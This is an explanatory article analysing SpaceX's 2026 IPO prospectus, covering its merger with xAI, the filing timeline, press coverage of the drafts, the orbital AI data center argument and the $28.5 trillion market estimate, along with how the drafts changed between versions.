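# How SpaceX's 2026 IPO Prospectus Presented the Company as an AI Business

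## SpaceX, xAI and the road to the public offering

SpaceX, formally Space Exploration Technologies Corp., is an American company that builds and launches rockets and sells internet access through its satellite network, Starlink. In February 2026 it took over xAI, the artificial intelligence company of its founder and chief executive, Elon Musk. Four months later it sold shares to the public in what was then the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever. In the prospectus for the offering, SpaceX said that most of its future market would be in AI, a business it had not owned at the start of the year. Investors and analysts have argued over that description since April 2026, when newspapers first quoted from a confidential draft.

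Musk started SpaceX in 2002 with the aim of colonizing Mars, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Its early business was carrying other people's cargo. SpaceX first reached orbit in 2008, later flew supplies and then astronauts for NASA, and from 2015 learned to land and reuse the lower stage of its Falcon 9 rocket, which made launches much cheaper. From 2019 it used that cheap capacity to launch thousands of its own Starlink satellites. By early 2026 Starlink brought in more than two-thirds of the company's revenue, according to Fortune (2026), while the rocket and AI divisions lost money. The AI plan follows the same reasoning as Starlink, which is that a company able to launch cheaply should find something worth launching in bulk.

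Musk kept SpaceX private through all of this. He explained in a 2013 email to employees that he did not want to list the company until its Mars ships were flying regularly, because public shareholders watch the share price and the next quarter's results, and a Mars program needs decades of spending before it returns anything. SpaceX could wait because private investors kept buying its shares and the company periodically arranged for employees to sell theirs.

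One such sale, in December 2025, valued SpaceX at $800 billion, and that month Musk confirmed that the company would go public, although it was not yet flying ships to Mars. Its plans had become too expensive to fund privately. Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, told staff that an offering could pay for frequent flights of Starship (the large, fully reusable rocket that SpaceX was still testing), AI data centers in space (solar-powered satellites that carry AI chips), a base on the Moon and missions to Mars. Orbital data centers were therefore already part of the case for going public when xAI was still a separate company.

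### The two mergers

xAI dates from 2023. World Auto Forum lists among its founders, besides Musk, engineers and researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The company trains the Grok language models and built a very large data center, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee. On March 28, 2025 it took over X, the social network formerly known as Twitter, which Musk had bought in 2022 for $44 billion. X's owners received xAI shares. Musk put xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, the latter being $45 billion less $12 billion of debt. He said the futures of the two companies were intertwined: X had users and a constant supply of fresh text, and xAI had models and chips.

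Ten months later, SpaceX acquired the enlarged xAI. The companies signed SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) on January 31 and closed the deal on February 2. Shareholders received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. People who worked for xAI could instead take $75.46 in cash for each share they already held free of restrictions.

Accounts of the deal disagree on xAI's valuation. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI, citing people familiar with the matter. Some later summaries give $1 trillion for SpaceX but $125 billion for xAI, which does not add up to the combined $1.25 trillion.

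The merger agreement confirms that the deal valued xAI at about $250 billion, not $125 billion. It gives a price of $526.59 per SpaceX share, which the companies used to calculate employees' taxes. Multiplying that by the exchange ratio of 0.1433 gives $75.46 per xAI share, exactly the cash alternative. (Some press reports, including Fortune (2026), mistook $526.59 for the price of an xAI share.) On January 30 xAI had about 3.19 billion shares outstanding, worth about $241 billion if every class converted at the same ratio. Adding the shares that xAI had promised to employees and to investors in its latest funding round brings the total to about 3.34 billion shares and $252 billion. As a second check, the exchange would have produced roughly 2.3 billion SpaceX shares in today's units, about 18 percent of all those outstanding on May 1. At a value of $125 billion, xAI's owners would have received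 about half that.

The $250 billion price is an uncertain measure of xAI's worth because no independent buyer bargained over it. Musk ran both companies, and the only director on xAI's board declared the terms fair. Still, the ratio was not obviously generous to xAI. KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* gives the last valuations before the merger as $230 billion for xAI and $800 billion for SpaceX, which would make xAI worth 29 percent of SpaceX. The merger put it at 25 percent, because both valuations rose that weekend but SpaceX's rose by more.

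Musk's stated reason was compute, meaning the chips, power, networks and buildings needed to train and run AI models. In his announcement, he argued that satellites in near-constant sunlight, with low running costs, would "transform our ability to scale compute". SpaceX's *S-1* (2026), filed publicly on May 20, repeated the argument to investors more soberly. The company wrote that its reusable rockets, satellite factories and operating experience could put large numbers of AI satellites into orbit quickly and at a reasonable cost.

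xAI's finances offer another possible reason for the merger. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars in debt, little revenue, well-funded rivals and regulators asking questions after its chatbot spread sexualized images. SpaceX's later *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lends this explanation some support. It disclosed three leases under which xAI subsidiaries rent computing equipment from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. The payments total about $20.2 billion over the life of the leases, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees them. The two explanations are compatible, because an AI developer would be useful to SpaceX's plan to put AI chips in orbit, and SpaceX's profitable satellite network could help fund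 xAI, which was short of cash.

The merger also required SpaceX to restate its earlier results as if it had already owned xAI and X. A company's accounts normally include an acquired business only from the day of purchase, but the rules differ when the same person controls both companies, as Musk did. The $18.7 billion of revenue that SpaceX reported for 2025 therefore includes advertising on X and subscriptions to Grok, and its loss for that year includes xAI's, although SpaceX owned neither company at the time.

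### What a prospectus is, and the terms in it

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, on a form called S-1. The main part of the form is the prospectus, in which the company must describe its business, publish audited accounts, state how it will use the money and disclose who controls it. It cannot sell the shares until the registration takes effect. The SEC's staff read the drafts and ask for changes, but the SEC does not vouch for the result, and SpaceX had to say so on the cover. The German regulator BaFin, which approved SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* for several European countries, likewise checked only that the text was complete, comprehensible and consistent. A prospectus is valuable as evidence because investors can sue over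 a material falsehood or omission in it, which they can rarely do over a post on social media.

Companies planning to go public may submit draft registration statements to the SEC confidentially. Congress introduced this option for smaller companies in 2012, and in 2017 the SEC extended it to all companies going public. A company can correct its text and accounts before rivals see them, and it can drop the plan without public embarrassment. It must publish the registration statement and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow, its series of presentations to investors, so anyone can now compare April's press reports about the draft with the draft itself.

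Any prospectus includes a long chapter of risk factors, which describe what could go wrong. The rules require this chapter, and it also protects the company, because courts give weight to specific warnings when disappointed investors sue over a forecast. The company and its lawyers therefore have a strong incentive to list too many risks, which makes a risk factor poor evidence that a failure is likely. It shows that they thought the failure possible and serious enough to mention.

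SpaceX's accounts show results separately for three parts of the company, called segments. Space is mainly rockets, Connectivity is mainly Starlink, and AI, later renamed Super Intelligence, contains xAI and X. The separate results let readers see which business earns money and which spends it.

Capital spending is money spent on things that last for years, such as data centers, satellites and factories. Companies deduct it from profit gradually, so common measures of financial performance can differ widely. For example, suppose a company builds a data center for $10 billion, expects it to last five years, rents it out for $3 billion a year and pays $1.5 billion a year for power and staff.

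| Measure, first year | How to get it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted EBITDA | Revenue minus running costs, ignoring the wearing-out of the building and chips | $1.5 billion profit |
| Operating income | The same, minus one-fifth of the construction cost | $0.5 billion loss |
| Cash after capital spending | Revenue minus running costs and the whole construction cost | $8.5 billion outflow |

All three results are correct. Adjusted EBITDA also omits interest, tax and any other items the company chooses to exclude, so it usually gives the most flattering picture of a business that builds a lot.

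A total addressable market is an estimate of the yearly sales a company could make if it won every customer in its markets. If a town has 1,000 households and each would pay $50 a month for internet access, the total addressable market is $600,000 a year, whether the company has 900 subscribers or none. The figure depends almost entirely on how the company defines the market. It is not a forecast, and SpaceX asked investors not to give "undue weight" to its market data.

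SpaceX's original *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warned that the company's estimates of market opportunity might prove inaccurate. By June 1, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had extended the warning to the company's ability to capture those markets. The amendment also replaced a list of research firms with reports, most of them titled and dated. One report, on the merits of data centers in space, came from the chief executive of Starcloud, a start-up that wants to build such data centers.

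### From first draft to first trade

The cover of the first draft is dated March 30, 2026, while Axios reported the confidential filing as of April 1. Both dates appear in accounts of the offering, but the difference matters little.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| March 30 | SpaceX submits the first draft to the SEC in confidence |
| May 7 | It submits a second confidential draft |
| May 20 | It files the first public version, the May prospectus, with price and number of shares left blank |
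| June 1 | Amendment No. 1, still without a price |
| June 3 | Amendment No. 2, with 555,555,555 shares at an expected $135 |
| June 11 | SpaceX sets the price at $135 and the registration takes effect |
| June 12 | Trading begins on Nasdaq under the symbol SPCX, and SpaceX files the final prospectus |
| June 15 | The sale closes |

SpaceX opened its roadshow on June 4 (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering*, 2026), 15 days after the public filing, which is the shortest interval the rules allow. Companies usually give a price range and settle on a figure after hearing what investors will pay, but SpaceX announced a price of $135 at the start and kept to it.

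SpaceX valued its shares at $526.59 each in the February merger, or about $105 after adjusting for the five-for-one stock split on May 4. Buyers in June paid 28 percent more per share than that adjusted price.

The banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares, which brought the total sold to 638,888,888 and the money raised to about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). At $135 a share, the company was worth about $1.77 trillion, based on the roughly 13.1 billion shares in existence after the basic offering. Musk kept about 82 percent of the votes, or 84.4 percent including shares he has options to buy, because most of his shares carry ten votes each and those sold to the public carry one. He holds more than nine-tenths of the ten-vote shares, whose holders also elect just over half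 of the board and are the only ones who can remove him as chief executive or chairman.

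## What the press reported in April 2026

For seven weeks after news of the confidential filing broke, the public knew SpaceX's prospectus only through journalists, and the earliest articles came from writers who had not seen it either. Much of the argument about SpaceX as an AI business dates from those weeks. Some of the April claims came from the document, some from unnamed people and some from the writers themselves, and later articles often confused these sources.

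### Reports from outside the filing

Bloomberg's *SpaceX has filed confidentially for IPO ahead of AI rivals* (Lipschultz and Ludlow, 2026) reported the filing on April 1, citing people familiar with the matter rather than the document itself. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, expected SpaceX to bring in nearly $20 billion of revenue in 2026, mostly from launches and Starlink, with less than $1 billion from xAI. By those estimates, AI was a small part of the business, and any case for SpaceX as an AI company had to rest on later years.

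Commentators made that case at once. FinTech Weekly (2026) wrote that SpaceX was "not going public as a rocket company", and noted in the same article that no public document was available. Oreskovic (2026), in *Can Elon Musk take SpaceX IPO to infinity and beyond?*, wrote that the "grand vision" behind a possible $1.75 trillion valuation involved colonies on Mars and data centers on the Moon. Oreskovic added that it was unclear how the parts of the company fitted together, and that betting on SpaceX meant betting on Musk. The $1.75 trillion figure came from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. By April 2, Bloomberg was reporting a target above $2 trillion, which the June price did not reach.

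In the Guardian's newsletter of April 7, Montgomery (2026) called SpaceX a "bizarre agglomeration" that the coming filing would have to explain. The headline, *An AI Company with an Arsenal of Spacecraft*, was one of several half-joking descriptions, alongside an online advertising company that launches rockets and a satellite company with a "psychotic chatbot". Despite the headline, Montgomery predicted that the two largest sources of income would probably be launch contracts with NASA and Starlink subscriptions, and considered data centers in space possible in theory but not a guaranteed business.

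### What Reuters saw

Two weeks later Reuters had some of the text. Echo Wang and Joe Brock wrote Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) from an excerpt of the first draft, and published it on April 21. They quoted three warnings:

- SpaceX's plans for orbital AI compute, and for industry in orbit, on the Moon and on other planets, were at an early stage and "may not achieve commercial viability".
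- Orbital data centers would run "in the harsh and unpredictable environment of space", where they could malfunction or fail.
- Any failure or delay with Starship "would delay or limit our ability to execute our growth strategy".

The reporters also compared the warnings with Musk's recent public statements. They told readers that the law requires such warnings, but this got less attention than the quotations.

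The first warning grew stronger as other outlets repeated it. Reuters' headline stayed close to SpaceX's own words. Gizmodo wrote in the headline of *Trillion-Dollar Flip-Flop?* that orbital data centers "may never make money". The Next Web's headline, *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*, turned the commercial doubt into a technical one, although a data center can work and still lose money. Both outlets relied on Reuters, and Gizmodo told its readers that it could not view the document or verify its contents. The original sentence is also broader than any of the headlines. SpaceX's lawyers had to make it true of lunar and interplanetary industry as well as satellites carrying chips, so it does not assess the satellites separately.

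On April 24, Reuters published *At SpaceX, AI is burning the cash that Starlink earns* (2026), by Aditya Soni and Sayantani Ghosh. They used financial excerpts to report that Starlink's operating income had doubled, that the AI unit had made a larger loss, and that AI had taken 61 percent of capital spending in 2025. Drawing on other sources, they also covered five large technology companies' plans to spend more than $600 billion in 2026, analysts' estimates that a million data-center satellites would cost trillions of dollars, and a newly revealed option to buy Cursor, a start-up that makes AI coding tools.

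Capital spending had more than doubled in a year and exceeded revenue by about $2 billion. The reporters inferred that SpaceX might have to raise more money within a few years if this spending kept growing faster than revenue. Shay Boloor, chief market strategist at Futurum Equities, told them the burden was manageable if AI revenue arrived on the schedule management implied. He also thought SpaceX's finances still looked like those of a rocket and satellite company, so buyers would be "paying upfront for a transformation" that was not yet clear in the numbers.

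### Who called SpaceX "AI-first"

The best-known phrase of the April coverage comes from the same article, in which Reuters wrote that Starlink's profits had "emboldened Musk to remake SpaceX as an AI-first company". Reuters used "AI-first" in its own narration, without quotation marks or attribution to Musk or the filing. The claim that the profits emboldened Musk is also Reuters' own, and financial accounts could not establish it.

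Other outlets soon made it less clear who had called SpaceX "AI-first". Particle.news' *SpaceX S-1 Centers IPO on AI Ambitions* (2026), a summary of the Reuters reports, said that the filing "recasts SpaceX as an AI‑first business". On April 27, DigiBangla Tech's *AI Ambition vs Revenue Reality* (2026), which drew on the Reuters analysis, put "AI-first" in quotation marks. A reader new to the story at the end of the month could easily have thought the label was SpaceX's own, but it is safer to treat it as a description by two reporters.

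"AI-first" may still be a fair description, though it fits SpaceX's spending much better than its revenue, most of which came from Starlink. On the cover of the first draft, SpaceX gave its main industrial classification as 7370, the code for computer programming and data processing, although there are other codes for spacecraft makers and communications companies. The code is only a hint, since a company that owns a social network might choose it too.

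### The warning beside Musk's promises

In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Musk called building AI data centers in space "a no-brainer". According to The Next Web, he said space would be the cheapest place for AI "within two years, maybe three at the latest". He said solar power there would cost a tenth as much as on the ground because it needs no batteries, and cooling would only require pointing a radiator away from the Sun. He also predicted that more AI capacity would be in orbit than on Earth within five years. After the merger in February, he called space-based AI "obviously the only way to scale".

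SpaceX made similarly confident claims to a regulator. On January 30 it applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellite systems, for permission to launch up to one million data-center satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the system as a first step toward a "Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the whole power output of its star. SpaceX also promised in the application that the system would have "little operating or maintenance cost". The company itself, and not only its chief executive, was therefore more confident when seeking a license than when writing warnings to investors who might one day sue.

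The Next Web called this a contradiction and suggested that SpaceX's own engineers and lawyers recognized how unproven the idea was. That reads too much into the warning, since someone who thinks orbital data centers will probably succeed can still agree that they "may not achieve commercial viability". But the warning does conflict with the certainty of "no-brainer" and "obviously".

The law accounts for most of the difference in tone. A company going public for the first time has an additional reason to list every risk. In 1995 Congress gave already-public companies a statutory defense for forecasts accompanied by meaningful warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings, so SpaceX could rely only on the courts' own willingness to give weight to its warnings. Its lawyers would have written something like the orbital warning whether its engineers were confident or not. The warning was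 also one of many. *The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets, Starship dreams* (2026) counted 36 pages of risk factors in the May prospectus.

Some of the other warnings are more useful than a statement that a plan may not succeed, which can hardly turn out to be false. SpaceX wrote that a failure with Starship "would" hold back its growth strategy, which states definitely what the strategy depends on. According to Particle.news, SpaceX also disclosed that it had no long-term chip supply contracts, a fact about the present that a court could check.

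SpaceX revised its risk factors after the April reports. The SEC sent its first comments on the draft on April 24, the same day as the second Reuters article. McKenna and Usvyatsky (2026), in *Post-mortem*, counted 56 comments, compared with an average of 22 in a recent sample of 50 offerings, and three more rounds followed. When the letters became public in July, they matched them to changes in the text and found that SpaceX had revised the risk factors, among other parts, at the SEC's prompting. Their earlier comparison of the first draft with the May prospectus, published in shortened form as National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026), also lists risk factors among the revisions but does not single out the orbital warning. The April quotation is therefore good evidence of what SpaceX wrote in March, but weaker evidence of the wording when it priced the shares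 in June.

SpaceX still promoted its plan for orbital AI computing in the offering documents. *SpaceX aims to launch orbital AI computing tests* (2026), a news report from the week of the listing, quotes them as calling SpaceX "the only company with a commercially viable path" to orbital AI compute at scale.

### What the excerpts could establish

An excerpt can prove that SpaceX wrote a sentence or reported a number, and later coverage supported the numbers reported in April. Reuters had reported a 2025 loss of about $4.9 billion on revenue of more than $18 billion, and Axios found the same loss and revenue of $18.67 billion in the public filing. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) confirmed the $28.5 trillion total addressable market that Reuters had reported a month earlier.

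Excerpts are much weaker evidence of what the prospectus emphasized. Two reporters would write opposite stories, while both quoting SpaceX accurately, if one had only the "commercially viable path" passage and the other had only the risk factor. Reuters did not disclose who had supplied its excerpts, so readers could not judge why they were seeing those passages and not others. SpaceX did not answer Reuters' requests for comment, which was to be expected because American rules limit what a company may say outside the prospectus while it prepares an offering. National Law Review points out that, under this arrangement, incomplete information may already have shaped investors' view of the company by the time they can compare the press's account with the filing.

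One claim from this period that has lasted is that Starlink and launches pay for SpaceX's AI expansion. Reuters wrote that SpaceX was "bankrolling its push with revenue from rockets and satellites". Excerpts can't settle the claim, but the figures in the article make it doubtful as stated. The rocket division lost money, so it had no profit to contribute. Starlink's operating income of $4.4 billion was smaller than the AI unit's operating loss of $6.4 billion, even before counting the roughly $12.7 billion that SpaceX spent on data centers and other long-lived assets for AI, so some of the money almost certainly came from outside the company.

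The other claim is that the valuation rests on data centers in orbit. The April coverage was still rather vague about this. Oreskovic had named Mars and the Moon, while The Next Web argued that SpaceX needed a credible orbital story to justify its price. Scientific American's *SpaceX's targeted $1.75-trillion valuation rests on engineering that hasn't happened yet* made the claim most plainly in June, saying the valuation depended on routine Starship flights and working orbital data centers. The first draft could not have confirmed this, because SpaceX had left the share price and the number of shares blank. The April coverage also gave a reason to doubt it. Reuters had reported that much of the $28.5 trillion market was AI for businesses, and SpaceX could sell that from data centers on the ground.

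## How the prospectus describes the company

Unlike the April excerpts, the full drafts show how much of the text SpaceX devoted to AI and where that material appears. The most useful part is the prospectus summary, the opening chapter in which a company makes its case to investors by explaining what it does and why it expects to grow.

### Where AI stands in the text

In the first draft, SpaceX gave its mission as making life multiplanetary, understanding "the true nature of the universe" and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". Musk gave Grok the purpose of understanding the universe, so SpaceX's mission now includes xAI's goal. To carry out the mission, the company said it would connect the world by satellite, harness the Sun to power "a truth-seeking artificial intelligence", and ultimately build a base on the Moon and cities on other planets. The line about the Sun stayed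 in the public version, and 1440's *SpaceX's S-1 or 'prospectus' revealed many previously unknown details about the company* highlighted it. On a literal reading, AI is a tool and the settlements are still the goal. The Musk quotation that opens the summary is about becoming a spacefaring civilization and does not mention AI.

In the business overview, SpaceX always lists AI third among its businesses, after rockets and Starlink. But it described xAI as "an integral pillar" less than two months after buying it, and used about two of the summary's first thirteen pages to argue for its AI computing plans, more than it gave to its rockets.

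Mars and the Moon still appear in the prospectus, but their roles have changed. SpaceX begins its explanation of why the company matters now with the danger of keeping humanity on one planet, and writes that it does not want people to share the fate of the dinosaurs. A page later, it discusses the electricity that AI consumes. SpaceX still describes the Moon as a stepping stone to Mars, but the Moon is now also part of its AI plan. The company expects a lunar presence to allow AI computing capacity to grow by terawatts a year (a terawatt is roughly the output of a thousand large nuclear reactors).

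The list of growth strategies is more telling than the mission. It has two entries for Space, three for Connectivity and six for AI:

- earning more from the AI platform
- selling to businesses and governments
- "digital human augmentation"
- more power and data centers on Earth
- data centers in orbit
- chips of SpaceX's own design and manufacture

Mars appears in the company's purpose but hardly at all in its plans for growth. It is not among the strategies for any of the three segments. SpaceX put it in a separate list, headed "Future Markets", with space tourism and asteroid mining. In the second draft, SpaceX specified that several of these markets, including passenger and cargo transport to Mars, "do not exist today".

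SpaceX also listed AI first among its planned uses of the money. It wrote that it would fund its growth strategy, including the expansion of AI computing, then launch sites and rockets, then satellite networks, with anything left over for general corporate purposes. It did not name the Moon or Mars, though Johnsen, the chief financial officer, had mentioned both when he told staff in December what an offering could pay for. Quartr's *Space Exploration Technologies (SPCX) Registration filing summary*, which covers a version with the $135 price, lists the uses in the same order and notes that management kept considerable freedom to change them.

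Neither account divides the money among these purposes or separates AI data centers on the ground from those in orbit. Recent spending is a better guide to how SpaceX might use the money than the order in which the purposes are listed. According to the second draft, SpaceX put $7.7 billion into AI in the first three months of 2026, or 76 percent of its $10.1 billion in capital spending. Quartr puts the expected net proceeds at $74.4 billion, which would cover less than two years of capital spending at that pace.

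(The figures for the proceeds need some care. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), dated June 3, offered 555,555,555 shares, which at $135 come to $75 billion, so fees and expenses accounted for about $0.6 billion. Two days earlier SpaceX had changed the terms so that the banks earned no fee on the extra shares covered by their option. Those shares added their full $11.25 billion and brought the net amount to about $85.7 billion. SpaceX announced $85.7 billion as its gross proceeds when the sale closed, but 638,888,888 shares at $135 come to $86.25 billion, so the announced figure looks like what the company kept after fees.)

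### The code on the cover

The covers of the May prospectus, the first amendment and both confidential drafts all carry 7370, the industry code for computer programming and data processing. The header of a notice that SpaceX (2026) filed on June 23, after the listing, has the same code and places the company under the SEC's technology office. The SEC uses these codes partly to decide which of its offices reviews a company's filings.

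SpaceX chose to register as a computing company, under industry code 7370, from the first draft onward, although computing and social media brought in 17 percent of its 2025 revenue. Alphabet and Meta also file under 7370. The covers do not show a switch from a spacecraft code, and there is no older prospectus to compare because SpaceX had never before registered shares for sale to the public. Private companies do not give this code when they report share sales; they tick an industry group on the form instead.

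### The argument for computing in orbit

SpaceX needed to explain why a rocket company should own an AI developer at all. Its explanation, spread over several pages of the summary, runs as follows:

1. Better AI requires more compute, and the companies that can add compute quickly and cheaply will lead.
2. More compute requires more electricity.
3. On Earth, the supply of electricity is not growing fast enough.
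4. In orbit, sunlight is almost constant and practically unlimited.
5. Only SpaceX can launch and operate enough satellites to use it.

"The logical path forward", SpaceX concluded, is to move power-hungry AI work into orbit.

SpaceX based its case for compute on the token, the small unit of text or image data that an AI model reads and produces. Cheaper tokens let a developer train more often and let its models reason for longer, which makes the models better and attracts users. SpaceX cited the reasoning models introduced in 2024, which gave better answers when they had more computing time. The example was sound, but the summary gives no figures for the relationship between compute and quality, and the example does not show that the company with the most compute will win. SpaceX came close to conceding this in the second draft. It divided the cost of a token into the model, the hardware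 and the energy, and expected an advantage in hardware and energy but claimed none in the model, the part that depends most on the quality of xAI's research.

SpaceX relied most heavily on outside research for its claim that power is in short supply. It wrote that data centers are expanding much faster than electricity generation, which "has remained largely stagnant outside of China". The sources listed in the second draft include a RAND study of AI's power requirements, an S&P forecast that data centers' demand for grid power will nearly triple by 2030, and a U.S. Energy Information Administration report titled *U.S. Electricity Generation in 2025 Hit a Record, Again*. Generation can reach a record while growing slowly, so the title does not refute SpaceX, but "stagnant" is a stronger word than the title suggests. There is good support for the claim that demand is rising quickly, but the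 claim that Earth cannot meet it is a forecast about how fast people will build power stations and grid connections.

SpaceX's record on the ground also complicates the argument for orbit. It brought the first part of Colossus into service in 122 days and the first part of a second Memphis site in 91. An ordinary 100-megawatt data center takes about two years, according to a benchmark SpaceX cited. By the second draft, the two sites together had about 1 gigawatt of compute. These figures are the best evidence in the argument, and they show that SpaceX can find power and build on Earth unusually fast. Orbit would be the better choice only if the shortage became severe at a much larger scale.

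SpaceX named power, chip manufacturing and data center construction as the physical constraints on AI. Moving data centers into orbit would not relieve a chip shortage. SpaceX plans to address that constraint through Terafab, a chip manufacturing project that it announced with Tesla in March 2026 and that Intel joined in April. The project's long-term goal is to make enough chips each year to draw one terawatt of power. The orbital plan at full size therefore depends on Terafab or on an enormous expansion by other chipmakers.

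SpaceX wrote that solar panels in space can produce more than five times as much energy per unit of area as panels on the ground. The physics behind this claim is sound. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, while a sunny desert site averages about 250 once nights and weather are included, a ratio of 5.4. But area seldom limits solar power on Earth, and the ratio leaves out the cost of launching the panels. SpaceX also wrote that the Sun accounts for 99.8 percent of the solar system's "energy". That figure is normally given for the Sun's share of the mass, and it has no bearing on whether a data center should be in orbit.

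SpaceX has launched more than 80 percent of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, but its goal for orbital computing would require launching far more than it has so far. It aims to add 100 gigawatts of compute a year, using satellites that carry 100 kilowatts per metric ton. That would mean launching a million metric tons a year, which is the figure SpaceX used. The drafts contain enough numbers to compare this goal with the company's launch record.

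| | Needed for 100 gigawatts a year | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Mass to orbit | About 1,000,000 metric tons a year | 2,213 metric tons in 2025 |
| Launches | 10,000 a year at 100 metric tons each | 170 in 2025 |
| AI compute | 100 gigawatts added each year, in orbit | About 1 gigawatt in total, on the ground |

SpaceX wrote that Starship's design "positions us to be capable" of launching a million tons a year. That is about 450 times the mass SpaceX launched in 2025, and 135 times what it had launched in its whole history by March 2026. At 100 tons per launch, it would take 10,000 launches a year, or about 27 a day. A later Starship with twice the capacity would need half as many. By the end of March, Starship had made 11 test flights, and SpaceX expected it to start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of the year. SpaceX's launch record shows that it is far ahead of its competitors,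 but provides little evidence of whether anyone can launch a million tons a year.

The prospectus includes a list of the company's "industry-defining achievements and historic milestones". SpaceX gives a year for each earlier entry, including its first rocket to reach orbit (2008) and its first booster landing (2015). The last entry is "The only company capable of building orbital AI compute at scale." It has no year because SpaceX has not built any. SpaceX defined orbital AI compute in the first draft's glossary as infrastructure "contemplated to be deployed in space".

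The argument leads to two benefits, speed and lower cost. A company that can launch its own power supply would not have to wait for a grid connection, so it could switch on the newest chips before its rivals. SpaceX was more cautious about cost. It believed that its data centers in orbit could "eventually" cost less than those on Earth, which allows for orbit to be more expensive at first, perhaps for years. In January, Musk had said that space would be the cheapest place for AI within three years at the latest.

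### The $28.5 trillion market

SpaceX estimated its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion and called it the largest "actionable" market "in human history". AI made up 93 percent of that estimate, and Bloomberg led its report on the public filing with the AI portion. The breakdown is the same in both confidential drafts and shows what SpaceX counted as AI.

| Market | Segment | Yearly sales | Share of total |
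|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise applications | AI | $22.7 trillion | 80% |
| AI infrastructure | AI | $2.4 trillion | 8% |
| Starlink broadband | Connectivity | $870 billion | 3% |
| Consumer subscriptions | AI | $760 billion | 3% |
| Starlink Mobile | Connectivity | $740 billion | 3% |
| Digital advertising | AI | $600 billion | 2% |
| Space-enabled solutions | Space | $370 billion | 1% |

Enterprise applications (AI software for businesses) make up four-fifths of SpaceX's total market estimate. Computing infrastructure worldwide, excluding China and Russia, accounts for 8 percent, whether in orbit or on the ground. The AI market includes advertising because X is in the AI segment, and SpaceX estimated the advertising market alone at well above its entire Space market. The estimate has no entry for the Moon or Mars.

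SpaceX earned 61 percent of its 2025 revenue from connectivity, which makes up 6 percent of the estimated market. Its AI revenue of $3.2 billion was about one part in 8,000 of the estimated AI market. Winning 1 percent of the enterprise market would add $227 billion a year, twelve times the whole company's 2025 revenue. Because such a small share would add so much revenue, a market estimate of this kind can support almost any valuation.

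SpaceX did not explain in the summary how it arrived at $22.7 trillion. It gave no year for the estimate there, said only that it had left out China and Russia, and referred readers to a later chapter for its assumptions. None of the 41 sources named in SpaceX's second draft has a title that describes a market for business AI software. The closest are the World Bank's figures for national output and *Digital Economy Trends 2026*, by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. SpaceX also said that some of its market data came from management's own calculations. It most likely started from a very broad measure of economic activity and counted a large part of it as a possible market for AI.

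The $22.7 trillion market estimate must include work that people now do and that AI might take over, because businesses worldwide spend only somewhat more than $1 trillion a year on software, by the usual industry estimates. The figure is about a quarter of the combined yearly output of every country except China and Russia. SpaceX and Tesla are jointly developing a product to do such work, called Macrohard, which is intended to imitate "digital workflows" up to entire business processes. The estimate therefore assumes that AI will replace or absorb a large share of paid work and that businesses will pay close to the old price for it. Many people in the AI industry expect AI to take over that much work, but the assumption about price is doubtful if several companies sell similar models, because competition would pass much of the saving to customers.

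According to the technology newsletter Newcomer, SpaceX is betting that orbital data centers will give it enough capacity to train models that rival those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and make tokens cheap enough to open up the business market. This fairly summarizes what SpaceX wrote, and it gives the satellites a much larger role than their share of the infrastructure market would suggest. But the satellites matter to the $22.7 trillion enterprise market only if the price of computing is what stops businesses from buying AI, and if data centers on the ground cannot lower that price. The market estimate doesn't depend on either condition, and would be the same if SpaceX launched no AI satellites.

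### What changed between versions

SpaceX filed its second confidential draft on May 7, less than two weeks before the public version. Most of its changes to the AI passages made the claims smaller or harder to check.

| Subject | First draft, March 30 | Second draft, May 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Key technical challenges of AI satellites | SpaceX had accomplished "all" of them | The same sentence without "all" |
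| Building cost of the second Memphis site | $2.7 million per megawatt, against a benchmark of about $12.3 million | "Considerably lower" than benchmarks, without figures |
| Future cost per token | The lowest | "Meaningfully lower" |
| Grok's performance | At the frontier on many kinds of test, within two years of xAI's founding | At the frontier on one science test, within two years of Grok's first release |
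| Starship V3 payload | Over 100 metric tons | 100 metric tons |
| Timing of the growth strategy | May take longer than expected | Also, the timeline for 100 gigawatts a year may be "difficult or impossible to determine" |

The word "all" had been hard to defend, because SpaceX wrote in the same passage of the first draft that it had solved "many" of the significant technical hurdles and that significant work remained. Removing the construction cost matters more to readers, since it was one of the few numbers in the AI argument that an outsider could compare with other companies' costs. SpaceX also moved the possibility that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability" into its main account of the company's challenges. The first draft had mentioned it only among the risk factors.

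The second draft also added a passage in which SpaceX expects the energy for its AI satellites to cost almost nothing once they are in orbit, and another on its agreement with Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. It was the first draft to include the dated list of outside reports, with a statement that SpaceX had not commissioned any of them.

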